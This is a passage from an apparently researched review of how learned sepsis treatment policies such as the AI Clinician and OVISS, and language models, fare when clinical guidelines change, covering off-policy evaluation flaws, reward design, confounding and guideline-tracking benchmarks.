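MIMIC-IV also shifts its dates but places each patient in a three-year group, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses these groups to develop a mortality model on 20,247 stays from 2008–2016 and test it on 10,895 later stays. The groups are approximate because an admission can fall in a year next to its group. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) instead sorts admissions by the `anchor_year` field, treating it as the real year. If the database shifts every date and reveals only the group, as the mortality study describes, that sort would not put admissions in chronological order.

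The boundary between the 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 groups is close to when the 2016 sepsis guidelines arrived. The 2021 edition arrived partway through a group, so an analyst can't tell which patients in that group came before it. None of the groups extends to 2026.

Even with exact dates, the analyst has to compare the policy with clinicians from the same period. In the drug example, "always treat" has a value of 70% in the second period. It would seem to save one patient in five if compared with the clinicians' 50% from the first period. Splitting the data by date also doesn't remove hidden confounding within each period, and it leaves fewer patients for the test.

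### Simulated trials

In a simulator, researchers can directly observe the results of a policy treating virtual patients. Frost and colleagues used one to check off-policy evaluation. They took 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, and modified the simulator so that decisions came at irregular times, as they do on a ward. A trained program acted as the clinician and generated the records. The researchers then trained three offline algorithms on the original records and on versions resampled to 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps.

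The policies trained on four-hour steps all did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the two- and four-hour data didn't reveal this because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions on the original data were reasonably accurate.

One cause is that resampling can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 1 p.m. and a nurse increases the insulin at 2 p.m. If both fall in the same window, and the program matches each treatment to measurements from the window before, the insulin seems to come first and cause the high glucose. In real insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that shared a window. Sun and Tang pair measurements and treatments in the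 same way, so their sepsis data may contain similar reversals, although nobody has measured how many. The simulated trial doesn't show how much harm this would do in sepsis, where the decisions and measurements are different and a patient's state has many more variables.

Simulators can handle some guideline changes better than patient records can. If a panel lowers a blood pressure target, researchers can change the reward and rerun the simulation without waiting for doctors to treat patients in the new way. However, the virtual patients' responses are based on designers' assumptions or older data, so the simulation can show whether a policy meets the new target but not whether the target is good for people. The results may also depend on the simulator's settings. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) simulated four clinical tasks and found that common algorithms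 performed inconsistently once patients varied in their drug responses or had missing measurements. Luo recommends comparing every learned policy with simple rules and ordinary supervised models.

### Scoring decisions against two editions

None of these methods measures whether a policy follows the guideline. An auditor can measure this by scoring each decision twice, against the edition in force when it was made and against the current one. The first score is fair to past decisions, but the second is more relevant to future patients.

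Suppose an auditor checks what a policy would have recommended for 1,000 decisions from 2023. In 100 of them, a patient of about 70 on norepinephrine has a MAP between 60 and 64 mm Hg. The 2021 target of 65 favours a higher dose, but the 2026 range of 60 to 65 doesn't. The policy raises the dose in 80 of these cases and leaves it unchanged in 20. The two guideline editions agree on the other 900 decisions, and the policy complies in 810 of them.

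Its score is 89% against the 2021 edition and 83% against the 2026 edition. The gap comes entirely from the decisions where the editions differ:

gap = (share that complies only with the old edition) − (share that complies only with the current one) = 8% − 2% = 6 points

The policy follows the old target in 80% of the cases that the change affects, even though the gap between the scores is only six points. The auditor should therefore report results for each changed recommendation as well as the total. A gap of zero can also mislead. If the policy had raised the dose in 50 of the 100 cases, both scores would be 86%, although half of those decisions would depart from the old edition and the other half from the new.

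A gap like this one shows where the policy still follows the earlier edition's advice. It doesn't show that anyone was wrong in 2023 or that patients would do better under the current edition; the auditor needs evidence about outcomes to establish either. Scores should count departures from strong recommendations separately from departures from conditional ones, and exclude decisions on which the guideline gives no advice.

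A policy may score higher against the current edition than the old one on these 100 patients either because it already followed the newer standard or because it gives every patient too little vasopressor. To distinguish these, the auditor can check a 50-year-old with a MAP of 55, for whom both editions recommend a higher pressure. A policy that leaves that patient's dose unchanged is probably just undertreating.

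A policy's scores against old and new standards can also differ for reasons other than a change in medical opinion. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* compared the recommendations of Watson for Oncology, a program that suggests cancer treatments, with two standards. Its "recommended" option matched the choice of present-day breast cancer experts in 78.5% of 223 reviews, and the treatment patients had received in 69.3% of 88 cases. Medical opinion may have changed between the two, but the experts were also choosing on paper, while the original doctors had to deal with real patients' wishes and circumstances. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

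This kind of audit needs real dates, so MIMIC-III can't support it, and MIMIC-IV can support it only for years that aren't close to a change of guideline edition. A hospital can use its own records, but it has to decide how soon after a new edition comes out to start judging treatment by it, since staff need time to read it and change local protocols.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder of six rungs, in which higher rungs depend on the lower ones and can't replace them. A guideline change can reopen questions on every rung, as the last column shows.

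| Rung | Question | What to check after a guideline change |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Whether the reward, actions and rules fit the new edition |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Whether they include patients treated in the newly advised way |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Whether the clinicians' baseline still describes usual care |
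| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Whether the tests covered a change like this one |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real use? | Whether the comparison group received care that is now out of date |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Whether overrides and outcomes have shifted since the change |

Most learned sepsis policies have reached only the third rung, which includes weighted importance sampling, fitted models and doubly robust estimates. A high value from any of these methods can't make up for a failure at the second rung, such as the missing date in the drug example. Splitting the data by date helps with the second and fourth rungs. Zhao adds that a stress test gives false reassurance if its worst case excludes the change that occurs. For a sepsis policy, that means testing it under different blood pressure targets and drug choices as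 well as in different hospitals.

Zhao also wants each claim about a policy to include the site, the patients, the workflow, how much authority the policy had and how researchers evaluated it. When a treatment's guideline changes every few years, the claim should also include the edition the comparison group's doctors followed. A policy that outperformed usual care in a 2024 trial would have outperformed doctors following the 2021 edition, and its advantage could shrink if those doctors have since adopted the same improvements.

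## How have learned sepsis policies fared against later evidence?

Researchers can now compare two learned sepsis policies with later evidence. The AI Clinician, from 2018, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, and OVISS, from 2025, recommends when to start vasopressin. Both looked better than doctors when evaluated on stored records. Trials have since found that giving less fluid and more vasopressor, as the AI Clinician generally recommends, makes little difference to average survival. The best time to start vasopressin is still uncertain. The guideline that a hospital might use to judge OVISS already cites OVISS.

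### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions from 2001 to 2012. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units between 2003 and 2016. They described each patient with 48 variables in four-hour steps, which a clustering algorithm grouped into 750 states. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, excluding those that clinicians had rarely used. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

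The team built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. The test records covered survival only to hospital discharge. On those records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for clinicians.

These values imply that better dosing of two common treatments would prevent at least 60% of deaths. Without discounting, a value V corresponds to a mortality of (100 − V)/200, which is about 8% for the policy and 22% for clinicians. Discounting widens the relative gap. If a stay lasts 14 steps, close to the average the team later reported, survival is worth about 88 at the start, and the implied mortality is about 2% for the policy and 18% for clinicians. Actual hospital mortality in the test records was 16.4%. By comparison, the 2001 trial of early goal-directed therapy reported a reduction in mortality of only about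 a third, and three larger trials failed to reproduce that result.

On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test records were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under the policy. When a doctor's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, but Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose at random.

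### The 2019 critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started from an odd result in the original paper. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the clinicians did.

They blamed weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. For the evaluation, the AI Clinician took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions. If a doctor departs from the advice once, with an action that clinicians choose 40% of the time in that state, that step multiplies the patient's weight by (0.01/24)/0.4, or about 0.001. A very sick patient who receives different treatment and dies therefore barely affects the policy's score, but counts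 fully towards the clinicians' score.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the policy with hourly steps, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, while the best rebuilt policy had an estimated value corresponding to about 30% mortality. Yet for one patient, the policy recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure. The reward counted only survival, so the policy was not directly rewarded for correcting low blood pressure.

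Their last main objection was to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on a vasopressor within one window. The average for that window may then look normal, and a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had tested a different model on a much narrower group. Including only patients who received both treatments leaves out the decision whether to start them, which is often the hardest one. The example patient was also unusual, because doctors had left the patient's MAP at about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

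These are good reasons not to judge the original policy by the rebuilt one, but they don't address the criticism of the reward that both models used. To that criticism, the reply argued that treating short-term numbers can worsen long-term survival, and that trials were already testing lower pressure targets. One of those trials, the 65 trial, later became the main evidence for the 2026 target of 60 to 65 mm Hg in older patients. Later evidence supports the team's doubts about a fixed target of 65, though it doesn't support leaving a patient's pressure at 50.

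The reply accepted that importance sampling had inflated the no-treatment policy's score by keeping only the healthiest patients. It denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out a simple bias towards no treatment, but patients whose doctors matched the policy at nearly every step could still differ from other patients in ways the records don't show.

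The team also simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match shows that the model can reproduce past care, but it doesn't test the model's predictions under different treatment.

The reply conceded that four-hour steps were coarse and that the policy might have learned some wrong decisions. It described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients. Ji and colleagues' rebuilt version made a clearly wrong decision when it recommended a vasopressor for a woman recovering from heart surgery.

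### Fluid trials after the AI Clinician

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited CLASSIC, a 2016 pilot trial in which patient outcomes all pointed towards a benefit from less fluid. The larger trial that followed did not confirm this. PracticeUpdate's *2023 Top Story in Respiratory Medicine* reports that patients received an average of about 1.5 litres over five days with restriction and 3 litres with standard care, with no difference in 90-day mortality.

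The CLOVERS trial came closer to the AI Clinician's advice because its restrictive strategy combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Mortality similar with restrictive vs. liberal fluid strategies for sepsis with hypotension* (2023), doctors at 60 American centres treated 1,563 patients for 24 hours with either this strategy or a liberal one that gave more fluid before vasopressors. Patients in both groups had already received a median of about two litres of fluid, according to JournalFeed's *CLOVERS RCT*. Mortality was 14.0% with the restrictive strategy and 14.9% with the liberal one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was from 4.4 percentage points lower to 2.6 points higher with the restrictive strategy. The investigators stopped the trial early because the groups were so similar.

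The AI Clinician's estimated advantage was about 14 to 16 percentage points. In CLOVERS, a gain of that size would have meant almost no deaths in the restrictive group. The trial makes it very unlikely that a general shift from fluid to vasopressors explains the estimated gain. But CLOVERS compared two general strategies, and the AI Clinician varied its advice from patient to patient. Such a policy could help by giving less fluid to some patients and more to others, even if neither strategy is better on average. The estimated gain must therefore come from tailoring the doses or from error, and given the problems with the evaluation, error is the more likely explanation for most of it.

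The 2026 panel's pooled estimate also showed no average difference in mortality, and the guideline permits either strategy after the first 30 mL/kg. The estimate doesn't include ARISE FLUIDS, a newer randomised trial of an earlier decision. NephJC's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) describes that decision as whether to give more fluid or start vasopressors after the first litre. The AI Clinician also advises at that stage, so the trial is relevant to any reassessment of it.

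### OVISS

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained OVISS on 3,608 patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. The patients were treated at five California hospitals from 2012 to 2023. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chooses only whether to start vasopressin, not the dose or when to stop it.

The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, treated between 2008 and 2020.

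| | Clinicians | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The largest difference is in how many patients would receive the drug. OVISS would start it in about 6,500 patients whose doctors never gave it, so the medians in the two columns describe different groups. Its median start is only an hour earlier than the clinicians', and in the Boston records it is an hour later (5 hours against 4). Hospitals also differed widely. Clinicians' median starting dose was 0.28 µg/kg/min in Boston and 0.6 in a group of Pennsylvania hospitals.

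Patients whose care matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Because about 41% of the test patients died, this odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, so the apparent reduction in risk is closer to 10% than to 19%.

### What the OVISS reward counts

The reward combines survival with four short-term measures. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive-care research, lists the points.

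| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient survives the hour | +1 |
| The patient dies | −20 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP rises from below 65 to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Vasopressin can earn several of these points whether or not it saves lives. It raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, which can earn two points. It may also lower the SOFA score, because the original version counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, and any fall in the score earns three more points.

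If the code checks every hour whether SOFA will be lower six hours later, it can reward one lasting fall in the score in six successive hours, for a total of 18 points, almost as much as the penalty for death. The Bottom Line criticises this use of future measurements because the learning algorithm already takes later rewards into account.

The points for survival can also make a death score as high as a discharge from intensive care, or higher. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). A patient who dies after 60 hours scores 40, before discounting.

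OVISS outscored clinicians by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) in weighted importance sampling, but those points include all of these effects. The odds ratio of 0.81 is better evidence because it is based only on deaths. It still depends on the reward, which determined the policy's advice. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all reward components equal weight, the results were no longer statistically significant.

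### Checks for confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, hour by hour, and then estimated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. This measure, the E-value, is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. A risk ratio of 0.9 gives R = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the figure they report. A hidden factor would need to be linked to both matching and survival by a ratio of at least 1.46, beyond everything already in the model, to account for the whole association.

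The records lacked the source of the infection and the time until doctors drained or removed it, and either could plausibly matter that much in septic shock. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the weaker end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, so a hidden factor of that strength could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

Two further tests looked for associations that shouldn't exist. Matching the policy did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test could reveal some errors in the analysis, but not the confounding that matters most, because being sicker raises a patient's risk of death without making it more likely that the death falls in an odd-numbered block.

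The other test replaced the policy with a rule that always started vasopressin two hours after shock began. Following that rule was not linked to lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). Kalimouttou and colleagues treat this null result as reassuring, but early vasopressin is a real treatment, so it is a strange choice for an exposure that should have no effect. If starting early helped most patients, this rule should have shown some benefit. The result does not support the idea that earlier is better, though it leaves open whether choosing the right patients helps.

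Other analyses weakened the finding. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps. The odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) with a discount factor of 0.95, and 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) after adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics in the Pennsylvania data.

The study also compared OVISS with three simple rules, all of which were linked to higher mortality than clinicians' usual practice. The rules started the drug only at a lactate above 4, a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, or a MAP below 65 at least 12 hours into shock. All three delay the drug until a patient is very ill. A fairer comparison would have been a rule to start it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, the median at which the policy did. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that doctors need a learned policy rather than a lower threshold.

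### Matching a rule and being assigned to it

A hypothetical example shows how matching can mislead. Suppose the timing of vasopressin has no effect, and surgeons quickly drain the infection in 500 of 1,000 patients. Of these, 30% die, compared with 50% of the others. The most attentive teams drain infections quickly and also tend to start vasopressin when the policy would. As a result, care matches the policy for 60% of patients with quick drainage and 40% of those without it.

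| | Quick drainage | No quick drainage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care matched the policy | 300 patients, 90 deaths | 200 patients, 100 deaths | 190 of 500 (38%) |
| Care did not match | 200 patients, 60 deaths | 300 patients, 150 deaths | 210 of 500 (42%) |

The odds ratio is 0.85, close to the one for OVISS, even though the policy's advice had no effect. An analyst could correct for this if the records included the time of drainage. A randomised trial would put similar numbers of quickly drained patients in both groups, even if no one had recorded drainage times. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, and they call for randomised trials before any bedside use.

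Patients can also seem to benefit from care that differs from what OVISS recommends. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. At least half of OVISS's recommended starts would be too early under this protocol. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't.

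Much of that gap may come from how the study defined adherence. Patients who never needed 0.25 µg/kg/min and never received vasopressin counted as adherent. The reported percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 adherent patients were these milder cases. Two-thirds of the non-adherent patients reached the threshold but did not get the drug. After adjustment for recorded severity, non-adherence was still linked to higher mortality (odds ratio 2.27, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85), but de Nadal warns that confounding may remain. Among the 19 patients who started early, 47.4% developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 13.2% of the 38 whose doctors withheld the drug above the threshold. These groups are too small to show whether early vasopressin is harmful.

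### Vasopressin trials and severity at the start

Randomised trials give weaker support for vasopressin. VASST found no significant overall difference in mortality. Its more favourable result in less severe shock could be due to chance, because the test for a difference between the severity groups gave p = 0.10. VANISH, published in 2016, compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine and focused on kidney failure. The Bottom Line counts both among the trials that failed to show a significant survival benefit.

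Prescott and colleagues pooled nine trials of adding vasopressin and found a risk ratio of 0.89, with a confidence interval that just included no effect. The OVISS result, converted to a risk ratio, is about the same. This agreement makes an effect of that size more plausible, but it doesn't validate the policy, because the trials didn't test whether a computer could choose the right hour to add vasopressin or whether 87% of patients should receive it.

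The kidney results look less consistent. In OVISS, matching the policy was linked to lower odds of needing dialysis or similar support (odds ratio 0.47). In the panel's two trials of vasopressin as the first drug, the risk ratio was 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92). The patients and comparisons differed, but the much larger observational effect may be another sign of confounding.

Patients who start vasopressin early may do better because they are less ill when they start it, rather than because of the timing. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) discusses a study by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients who received the drug. Compared with patients who started it at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 9 micrograms a minute, those who started at 28 had nearly twice the odds of death, and those who started at 72 had nearly four times the odds. Each extra 1 mmol/L of lactate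 was associated with a 16% higher risk. After adjustment for norepinephrine-equivalent dose and lactate, the time since shock began made no significant difference.

For a 70 kg patient, 9 and 28 micrograms a minute are about 0.13 and 0.40 µg/kg/min, so this range includes the medians for both OVISS and clinicians. Patients who start vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose may do better because they are less ill. But the study doesn't show that waiting is safe. If a delay allows shock to worsen and the norepinephrine dose to rise, adjusting for that dose removes part of the delay's harm from the estimate. Everyone in the study received vasopressin, so it can't show what would happen to the many patients whom only OVISS would treat. The study also isn't fully independent of OVISS, because its records came from two of the three databases used in OVISS's external tests.

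### The guideline's citation of OVISS

In the 2026 guideline, Prescott and colleagues call the panellists' median starting dose, 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, similar to the doses in the OVISS study. It is slightly closer to the clinicians' median in that study than to the model's.

The citation had little direct effect on the guideline because it appears only in the note on the panel's own practice, which isn't guidance. The recommendation to add vasopressin is based on the nine pooled trials and would be the same without OVISS. The two publications also share an author, Derek Angus. That is unsurprising in a specialised field and isn't evidence of improper influence, but it is another reason not to treat them as entirely separate sources.

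The indirect effect could be larger. A hospital that wants a specific dose in its protocol may use the doses in the note, since the recommendation gives none. Its doctors would then start vasopressin earlier, and their decisions would enter the records. A policy trained on those records might recommend a similar dose, and a later panel might see this as support for its practice.

Some of this had already happened before 2026. The doctors in the OVISS data had worked under earlier editions of the same guideline. When the study came out, CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quoted Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist, who said the result reassured her that she should keep following current guidelines. The guideline's next edition then cited the study.

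A learned policy's agreement with a guideline is evidence for the guideline only if the policy would agree less often when the guideline is wrong. Suppose a guideline recommends starting treatment early, and the evidence gives it a 50% chance of being right. If an independent policy would agree with the guideline 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, agreement raises that probability to 75%. A policy that learned from doctors who follow the guideline might agree 90% of the time when the guideline is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement would raise the probability only to 53%.

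The doses in the practice note are therefore not an independent check on OVISS or a later version of it. The nine trials can still provide evidence about vasopressin, because patients were assigned to receive it at random rather than by the guideline or a learned policy.

### Tests on patients

The experiments by Nagendran and colleagues, Festor and colleagues, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not involve treating patients, so they can't show whether a learned sepsis policy helps more patients survive.

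OVISS gave no advice on fluids, and no doctor in the study saw its recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues list the lack of prospective testing as the first limitation of their work. But a 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, calls OVISS a "prospective validation study" of advice on vasopressors and fluids, and reports greater adherence to the AI's suggestions.

The 2026 guideline lists two ongoing trials, NCT06217562 and NCT06464510, that could provide better evidence on when to start vasopressin. If starting earlier reduces deaths, that would support OVISS's general advice to start earlier, but a trial of fixed starting points would not show that OVISS's hour-by-hour choices are better than a simple threshold. To test those choices, researchers would need to randomise patients or clinical teams to care with or without the policy's advice.

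Such a trial would need about 4,700 patients to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the policy cut mortality from 41% to 37%, roughly what the OVISS result implies. That is more than three times as many patients as in the nine pooled vasopressin trials. This estimate assumes that every doctor in one group follows the policy and that care in the other group doesn't change. If doctors in the comparison group started vasopressin earlier because of the guideline's practice note, the difference between the groups would shrink and the trial would need even more patients.

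## Do language models follow the guideline in force?

A language model that advises on treatment is also a learned policy. Given a description of a patient, it assigns probabilities to possible replies, and each reply may recommend one or more treatments. It can suggest vasopressin by name or advise removing fluid, because it isn't limited to 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

A language model also differs from the sepsis policies in where its standard comes from. Most of its medical knowledge comes from text written over many years, which may include several editions of the same guideline. That text probably contains the single blood pressure target of 65 mm Hg far more often than the lower 2026 range for older patients. But a user can paste the new edition into the question, and the model can apply it without retraining.

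### Current and superseded answers

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test of which guideline edition models follow. The researchers searched a public archive of medical papers and linked successive editions of the same guideline into 3,411 guideline histories. From these they drew 721 differences between an older and a newer edition and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. One option follows the current edition, one follows the superseded edition, two are plausible but match neither, and the last is "I don't know".

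OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.69% of the time, the superseded one 15.05% and one of the other two treatments 2.87%. The remaining replies were "I don't know" or invalid. When GPT-5 picked a wrong treatment, it picked the superseded one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong treatments.

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training text ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in that text because fewer people have cited them yet. If so, a model may have learned a guideline poorly even when the guideline came out well before that date.

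The models were much worse at recalling past editions, which an auditor needs to judge an old decision. When a question named the older edition's year, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for current guidance. In another test, the researchers asked whether a statement matched the guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right year in 3.64% of cases, apparently 2 of 55. The test is harsh because each case requires 54 answers. If one wrong answer fails a case, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only about a fifth of cases.

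Search tools changed accuracy by −3.15 to +5.6 percentage points on questions about current guidance, and raised it by as much as 14.14 points on questions about past editions. GPT-5 without tools scored 79.7% in this comparison, nine points higher than in the main test, so a change of a few points is weak evidence that the tools helped or hurt. In one failure that the researchers examined, the tools found the right guideline but also returned web pages that conflicted with it.

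### Results for newer models

Stronger models released since then do well on a related test. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about current Australian rules. Without access to any documents, GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 92.7% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 86.1%, and the weakest model answered 51.5%. More than half of the questions concern billing and drug subsidies, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models would treat patients.

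Epstein also asked each question with the relevant rule included. Of 791 cases in which a model failed at least once, 684 (86%) were wrong without the rule and right with it. Another 81 were wrong both times, and 26 were wrong only with the rule. Some of the wrong answers gave an older rule or another country's.

Epstein separately scored five of the 142 questions, which concern immunisation choices on which the guideline gives no directive. In 82% of answers to these questions, models stated one anyway. A model could make the same mistake with vasopressin by presenting a norepinephrine dose as the guideline's threshold when the 2026 panel set none. Keeping a test up to date is also hard. Epstein's own answer on acute rheumatic fever didn't match the current guideline until a correction in October.

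Supplying the new text doesn't guarantee that a model will use all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, but only 77.9% of its answers fully incorporated them. An answer can miss that strict standard through a minor omission, and 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct. About one in twelve was still clinically wrong, even though the model had been given the update.

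Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, but in only 3.0% when a revision added a new recommendation. The 2026 sepsis guideline changes the strength of several recommendations, such as the now weaker preference for norepinephrine over vasopressin. An instruction to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not clearly increase how often answers fully incorporated the revision.

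### Changed and regional guidance in patient cases

In November 2026, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, asked seven of Google's Gemini models to write treatment plans for a set of cases rather than answer multiple-choice questions, which show the right answer among the options. They based the cases on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians that has US and international editions. One set has 630 cases from recently updated topics, and another has 731 cases with separate US and international answers. One of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded every plan on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as following the guidance.

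One case is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Until 2025, US guidance advised medication for such patients only if their risk was at least 10%, so he would have been told to change his diet and habits. The threshold is now 7.5%, so he should also start medication.

On the updated topics, the models followed current guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated document raised it by 15.0. Supplying the old document lowered every model's score well below its unaided level. A hospital that attaches a guideline to each question and forgets to replace it when the guideline changes could therefore get worse answers than one that attaches nothing.

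Unaided models also scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions of the regional cases than on the international ones. They sometimes used British terms while applying American thresholds. Giving them the matching edition raised their average scores to 82.4% on the US versions and 77.0% on the international ones.

The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers didn't validate it on the updated or regional cases. It also graded its own plans and those of closely related models, which could bias the scores. A high score means only that a plan follows the guidance, which may be wrong for a particular patient, as in the ankle swelling case that Kaul and Khurshid describe.

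### Two current guidelines for one patient

For some patients, using the newest guideline doesn't settle the treatment, because current guidelines differ between countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. US guidance recommends a statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk, while UK guidance routinely offers one only at a risk of 10% or more.

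A search that ranked documents by date would recommend the most recently published guideline. A model needs the patient's location, and even that identifies only the local standard. If a statin lowered her risk by a quarter, doctors would have to treat about 89 women like her for ten years to prevent one case of cardiovascular disease. Two panels could accept that figure and still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the cost and side effects. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) likewise attributes differences between national guidelines partly to economic conditions and preferences.

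Conflicts also arise within one country. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) examines 12 Chinese guidelines. For a patient with both heart failure and chronic kidney disease, the cardiology guidelines advise four types of drug, while the kidney guidelines emphasise three, leaving out beta-blockers. The guidelines also set different minimum levels of kidney function for using SGLT2 inhibitors, which are on both lists. Older guidelines often set the minimum at 30 mL/min/1.73 m², and newer ones at 20 or 25. The minimum fell as evidence accumulated, so the date is a good reason to prefer the newer advice here, though a later date alone would not justify switching in the statin case.

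### Retraining, retrieval and supplying the guideline

The three main ways to bring a model up to date are to train it further, to have a search program retrieve documents for each question, and to choose the right guideline in advance and give it to the model.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, studied further training. They asked Qwen3-4B whether recommendations from current US cancer guidelines were correct. Whenever it rejected one, they recorded its preferred answer and an explanation of the difference, then turned these contrasts into training questions in four formats. Extended matching was the most successful format. It gives several patients one shared list of possible answers, so the model has to distinguish between similar cases to match each patient to the right answer.

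The main test was to name the correct stage of cancer for 1,992 patients. The researchers also checked general clinical ability with HealthBench Professional.

| Update to Qwen3-4B | Correct cancer stage | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training with extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training with short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
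| Direct editing of stored facts (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |

Extended matching brought this small model close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% without any update. Editing helped almost as much with staging but badly damaged the model's general ability. But the training questions came from the model's mistakes, whether or not a guideline had changed, so some of the gain may come from ordinary learning about cancer. Staging is also a different task from choosing treatment.

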